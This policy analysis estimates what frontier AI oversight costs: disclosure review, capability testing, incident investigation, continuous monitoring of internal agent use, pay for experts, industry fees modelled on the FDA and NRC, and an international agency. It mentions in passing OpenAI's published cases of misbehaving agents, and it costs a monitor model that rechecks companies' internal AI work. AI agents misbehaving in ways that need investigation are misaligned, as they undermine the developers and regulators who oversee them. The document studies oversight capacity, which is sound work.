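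Reviewing disclosures also costs about the same however rich the firm is, provided the regulator sets the format and length of the reports. The regulator still needs staff to read them, as the case of the thrifts that lost their supervisors shows.

Checking a specific claim costs less than any other oversight function when an outside party holds the records. The check that would probably have exposed Madoff would have cost about $10,000. Outside parties hold few such records on AI firms. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can verify how it divides its computing power between safety and other work. A law requiring cloud providers to report large customers' computing use would help, although it wouldn't reveal what the computing was for.

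Capability testing is harder to classify. The computing it requires costs well under 1 per cent as much as the final training run, but that share is probably rising. The cost depends mainly on the model's capabilities, which tend to increase with the developer's spending. A developer can also raise the tester's costs by releasing models more often. But the law can require the developer to supply the model and the tokens free.

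The cost of investigating incidents depends on their number and complexity. If each of OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaving agents took three people two months to investigate, the total would be about 9.5 person-years, or $3.3 million at IFP's cost per employee. A company can prolong an investigation by withholding logs or disputing requests. Rules that require companies to keep logs and hand them over by a deadline limit this and cost little to write.

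Continuously monitoring internal development costs much more, because there is more to monitor as a company uses more AI. Suppose a tenth of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to running agents for its own work, and a monitoring model rechecked a twentieth of that work at the same cost. The monitoring would cost about $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's whole budget. The company would have to pay for this, and the regulator's own staff could check a sample of what the monitor flagged and what it missed.

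Litigation gives the firm the most power to raise the regulator's costs. As the contest model showed, a firm's spending depends on what it could lose in the case rather than on its total wealth. A regulator therefore needs to nearly match the firm's spending in a few large cases. Outside experts alone cost $25 million or more in a monopolisation case. Simpler duties and a different burden of proof reduce the amount the regulator needs to spend.

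Only independent research at the frontier would require the regulator to match the firm's own spending on the same work. To learn how changes in training affect a frontier model's behaviour, a public body might have to train comparable models itself. One $500 million training run would use more than five years of UK AISI's budget. Small models are cheaper to study, but the results may not hold for large ones. A legislature could instead require developers to run experiments that the regulator designs, which would cost the public far less but leave the regulator dependent on the developers' staff and computers.

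| Function | Does the cost rise with the firm's spending? | Can the law move it to the firm? | Can the firm raise it at will? | What the regulator needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Hardly | Partly, at some risk to independence | Somewhat, through objections and lawsuits | Threshold capacity, because one rule covers every firm | Thin for AI |
| Reviewing disclosures | Hardly | Mostly, since firms prepare the reports | Only if firms choose the format | Threshold capacity, because sampling works at any volume | Good for banks, thin for AI |
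| Checking a specific claim | No | Partly, through duties to keep records | Rarely, if outsiders hold the records | A few skilled people, because each check is small | Strong, but mainly from the Madoff case |
| Testing capabilities | Indirectly, as models improve | Mostly, through free access and tokens | Somewhat, through frequent releases | Threshold capacity that rises each year, because tasks get longer | Good on computing, thin on staff and laboratory trials |
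| Investigating incidents | Partly | Mostly, through duties to keep and produce logs | Yes, unless deadlines are strict | A permanent team that can borrow staff, because incidents come in bursts | Thin |
| Watching internal development | Yes | Yes, but it needs independent checks | Yes, by changing its systems | Monitoring on the scale of the firm's AI use, at the firm's expense | Thin, a few METR projects |
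| Litigation | It rises with what the firm could lose | Partly, if losers pay | Yes | Near parity in a few cases, because the firm can answer every move | Moderate, few verdicts |
| Independent research at the frontier | Yes, almost in proportion | Only by using the firm's own systems | Yes, with each larger model | Parity, or directed experiments at the firm | Thin |

The verdicts apply to regulators that can use the legal powers in the table. The American testing centre can't compel a developer to hand over logs, so it may be unable to carry out even an investigation that needs few resources.

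### Pay per expert

Even where a function needs only a small team, the regulator has to hire people whom frontier developers also want. Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 each per month (about $1.28 million a year) (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

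The most direct pay comparison is in London, where OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both hire. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, and its accounts show average pay of about £2.32 million including shares, as reported in Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). Without shares, the average was about £794,000, more than five times the top salary in AISI's 2026 job advert *Misuse Red Team*.

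| Employer | Yearly pay per person | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 ($88,000 to $196,000) | salary and technical allowance, 2026 |
| EU AI Office | €53,400 to €77,300 ($63,000 to $91,000) | basic salary for contract specialists, before allowances |
| Anthropic | about $1.28 million | average employee cost, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate |
| OpenAI in Britain | about £2.32 million ($3.1 million) | average pay and shares, 2025 |

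The EU figure comes from an advert on EU Bubble Jobs (2026) for another part of the Commission that recruits in the same function group. EU staff pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than it looks. The company figures overstate the cash a new researcher gets, because they include shares, whose value has risen quickly. They also cover all employees, not just technical ones.

Paying 40 experts Anthropic's average pay would cost about $51 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's wage bill but five times the American testing centre's appropriation. A government could therefore afford parity in pay, though not within the centre's present budget.

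A public body probably doesn't have to match the firms' whole pay package. UK AISI's advert mentions staff who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and offers early access to models, freedom to publish and influence on policy. Its technical allowance nearly doubles the base salary at the top grade. But the institute's careers page describes two prominent researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as its former chief scientist and former research director. The page doesn't include their reasons for leaving, and nobody has published how many experts public bodies lose over pay alone.

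The EU could improve its recruitment cheaply. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027. The contracts start at one year, with extensions up to six. Only EU citizens can apply, and they must also pass a separate selection test. The Commission can postpone or cancel the hiring if the budget falls short. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors visas. Raising all 40 posts from the top of the EU scale in the table to UK AISI's top salary would cost about €3.5 million a year. Longer contracts and wider eligibility would cost less, though they might require changes to EU staff rules.

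### Fees from the industry

Some regulators already charge the industry for functions whose cost rises with its activity. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, and companies also paid just over $400,000 a year for each approved product in the programme, up to a limit. *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, is the main source for these figures. Charging $4.3 million for each of 20 frontier models a year would raise $86 million, slightly more than IFP's estimate, and add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run.

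The drug fees sped up approvals. GAO found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, credits the fees with largely ending the lag between drug approvals abroad and in the United States. The faster pace may have harmed safety. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed their data. Until 2002, Congress also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money went to the work the companies most wanted done.

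Congress tried to stop fees from replacing public money. According to the FDA, the agency can collect them only if its appropriation and its own spending on drug review stay above their adjusted 1997 levels, and if Congress approves the amounts each year. These minimums are low, and between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 the agency's public funding rose by about 2 per cent while its fee income rose by more than 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fees supplied roughly nine-tenths or more of the $1.02 billion total increase.

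Companies can also bargain over the terms. The FDA's power to charge drug fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, which happens every five years after talks with the industry. Law360's *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms* (2026) reports that trade associations in the current talks asked for more predictable and efficient reviews. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that the fees provide about 70 per cent of the FDA's drug-review funding. Wanting a competent reviewer is reasonable, but an agency that would lose that much if the talks failed is in a weak position to refuse. The ITIF paper also reports that the government cut 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, so fees don't protect a regulator from its own government either. RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting PDUFA* reports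 that researchers at Yale concluded that the agency needs the fees but should reform them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee formula is harder to bargain over. The commission bills a company by the hour for work on that company's application or inspection, so a company that makes the work harder pays more. It then recovers most of the remaining budget through annual fees on licence holders. The NRC (2026) fee rule applies this formula to a budget of $971.5 million. The industry pays roughly 84 per cent of that, because fees don't cover about $152 million of activities.

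That protection has weakened. Under the new rule, the NRC's regular rate is $337 an hour, but it charges $154 for some work on advanced reactors, and it has introduced fixed caps on service fees. If a review costs more than its cap, other companies or taxpayers presumably pay the difference. The caps give applicants certainty, which small companies may need, but they also give a company less reason to submit a complete and orderly application.

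Fees for AI oversight would carry a greater risk of capture because there are few developers. If five firms paid equal shares, each would supply 20 per cent of the regulator's income, more than Washington Mutual gave the agency that failed to discipline it. A legislature could reduce the risk by setting a permanent fee by formula and letting the regulator spend the money on any function. It could also keep enough public money in the budget to cover the threshold capacity, so that no developer could shut down oversight by withholding a payment.

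### How the $84 million estimate works

IFP divided the American centre's work into four parts. Building tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and a total cost of about $350,000 per employee. It added support staff and overheads to the $52 million for these four parts. It then set aside 10 per cent of staff costs for contractors and grants, and 8 per cent for computing.

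Those percentages imply about $5.7 million for computing and a staff of somewhat under 200. IFP also priced a limited version at $26 million a year, which would run basic tests but do little international work. The president's budget request of $27 million for fiscal year 2027 would cover that version, but the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill would not.

The centre seems to have two budgets because IFP's $15 million figure adds half of a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, to the $10 million appropriation.

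The method is sound for a body whose tasks are fixed, but it leaves out several costs. IFP expects tests to last for many years, but METR's tasks already give unreliable results for the strongest models. The computing allowance may also be too small. Unless developers provided the tokens for free, the 80 evaluations a year priced earlier would cost about $14 million, even if testers reserved billion-token runs for the hardest tasks. IFP expects other agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so part of the cost would appear in their budgets. The Federation of American Scientists budgets $155 million to $275 million to set up a centre with its own high-security computing facilities, plus $67 million to $155 million a year.

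IFP's flat salary is also a weakness, since IFP acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Paying 20 senior researchers $1 million each instead of $350,000 would add $13 million a year. The estimate also covers only the functions that the Action Plan gives the centre. It leaves out enforcement, lawsuits and continuous monitoring inside companies, so it can't serve as a full regulator's budget.

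### What an international agency would cost

An international agency could avoid most of the expensive functions by leaving them to national bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the accounts that countries keep of their nuclear material. The proposed agency would harmonise national rules, build on the existing network of AI safety institutes and monitor whether countries enforced their own rules. Countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects it to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest developers.

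National bodies would then handle litigation, most investigations and the daily watch over companies. The agency would write shared tests, repeat some national results and inspect the national bodies' work. The following budget is only an illustration, using IFP's cost per employee:

| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests and standards | IFP's figure for this work | $24.6 million |
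| Repeating a quarter of 80 national evaluations | 30 staff and $3.5 million of computing | $14 million |
| Checking national oversight of 10 developers | 5 staff for each developer | $17.5 million |
| Support | 1 person for every 6 others | $8.8 million |
| Secure computing facility | the Federation's set-up cost, spread over ten years | $15.5 million to $27.5 million |
| Total | | $80 million to $92 million |

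Countries save the most by sharing the work of building tests. Ten countries that each built the same set would spend $246 million in total, compared with $24.6 million for one shared set. But developers could train their models for a single shared set, and a mistake in it would affect every country. National bodies would benefit from keeping some private tests of their own.

If the agency's budget were a share of developers' spending, it could change greatly from year to year. Anthropic's revenue is close to its spending, and one per cent of that revenue would have been about $56 million at the annual rate of the third quarter of 2025 and $680 million a year later. The number of developers, rules and tests didn't grow twelvefold in that year, and the agency could not have hired that fast. A percentage would at least spare the agency from asking governments for an increase every year. It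 makes more sense for continuous monitoring, where developers could be required to devote a fixed share of their internal computing to monitoring that the agency could inspect.

The cheaper budget depends on national bodies being able to test models and share their results. If the American centre's budget stays at $10 million and it doesn't publish its results, the agency would have little to check and might have to test American models itself. A government might also protect its own developers or refuse to share sensitive findings. Belfield's proposal to withhold chips would put pressure on importing countries but hardly any on the United States, which controls much of the supply.

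Detecting secret training would be another cost. Belfield discusses a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. Because the auditor checks only a sample, the cost should rise much more slowly than the number of chips, and data-centre operators could pay for the equipment. The method works only for chips that the agency knows about. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will remain limited to a few companies with huge data centres. If many smaller developers could train dangerous models, the agency would need inspectors for hundreds of firms, and its budget would have to grow with the number of firms even if none of them was rich.
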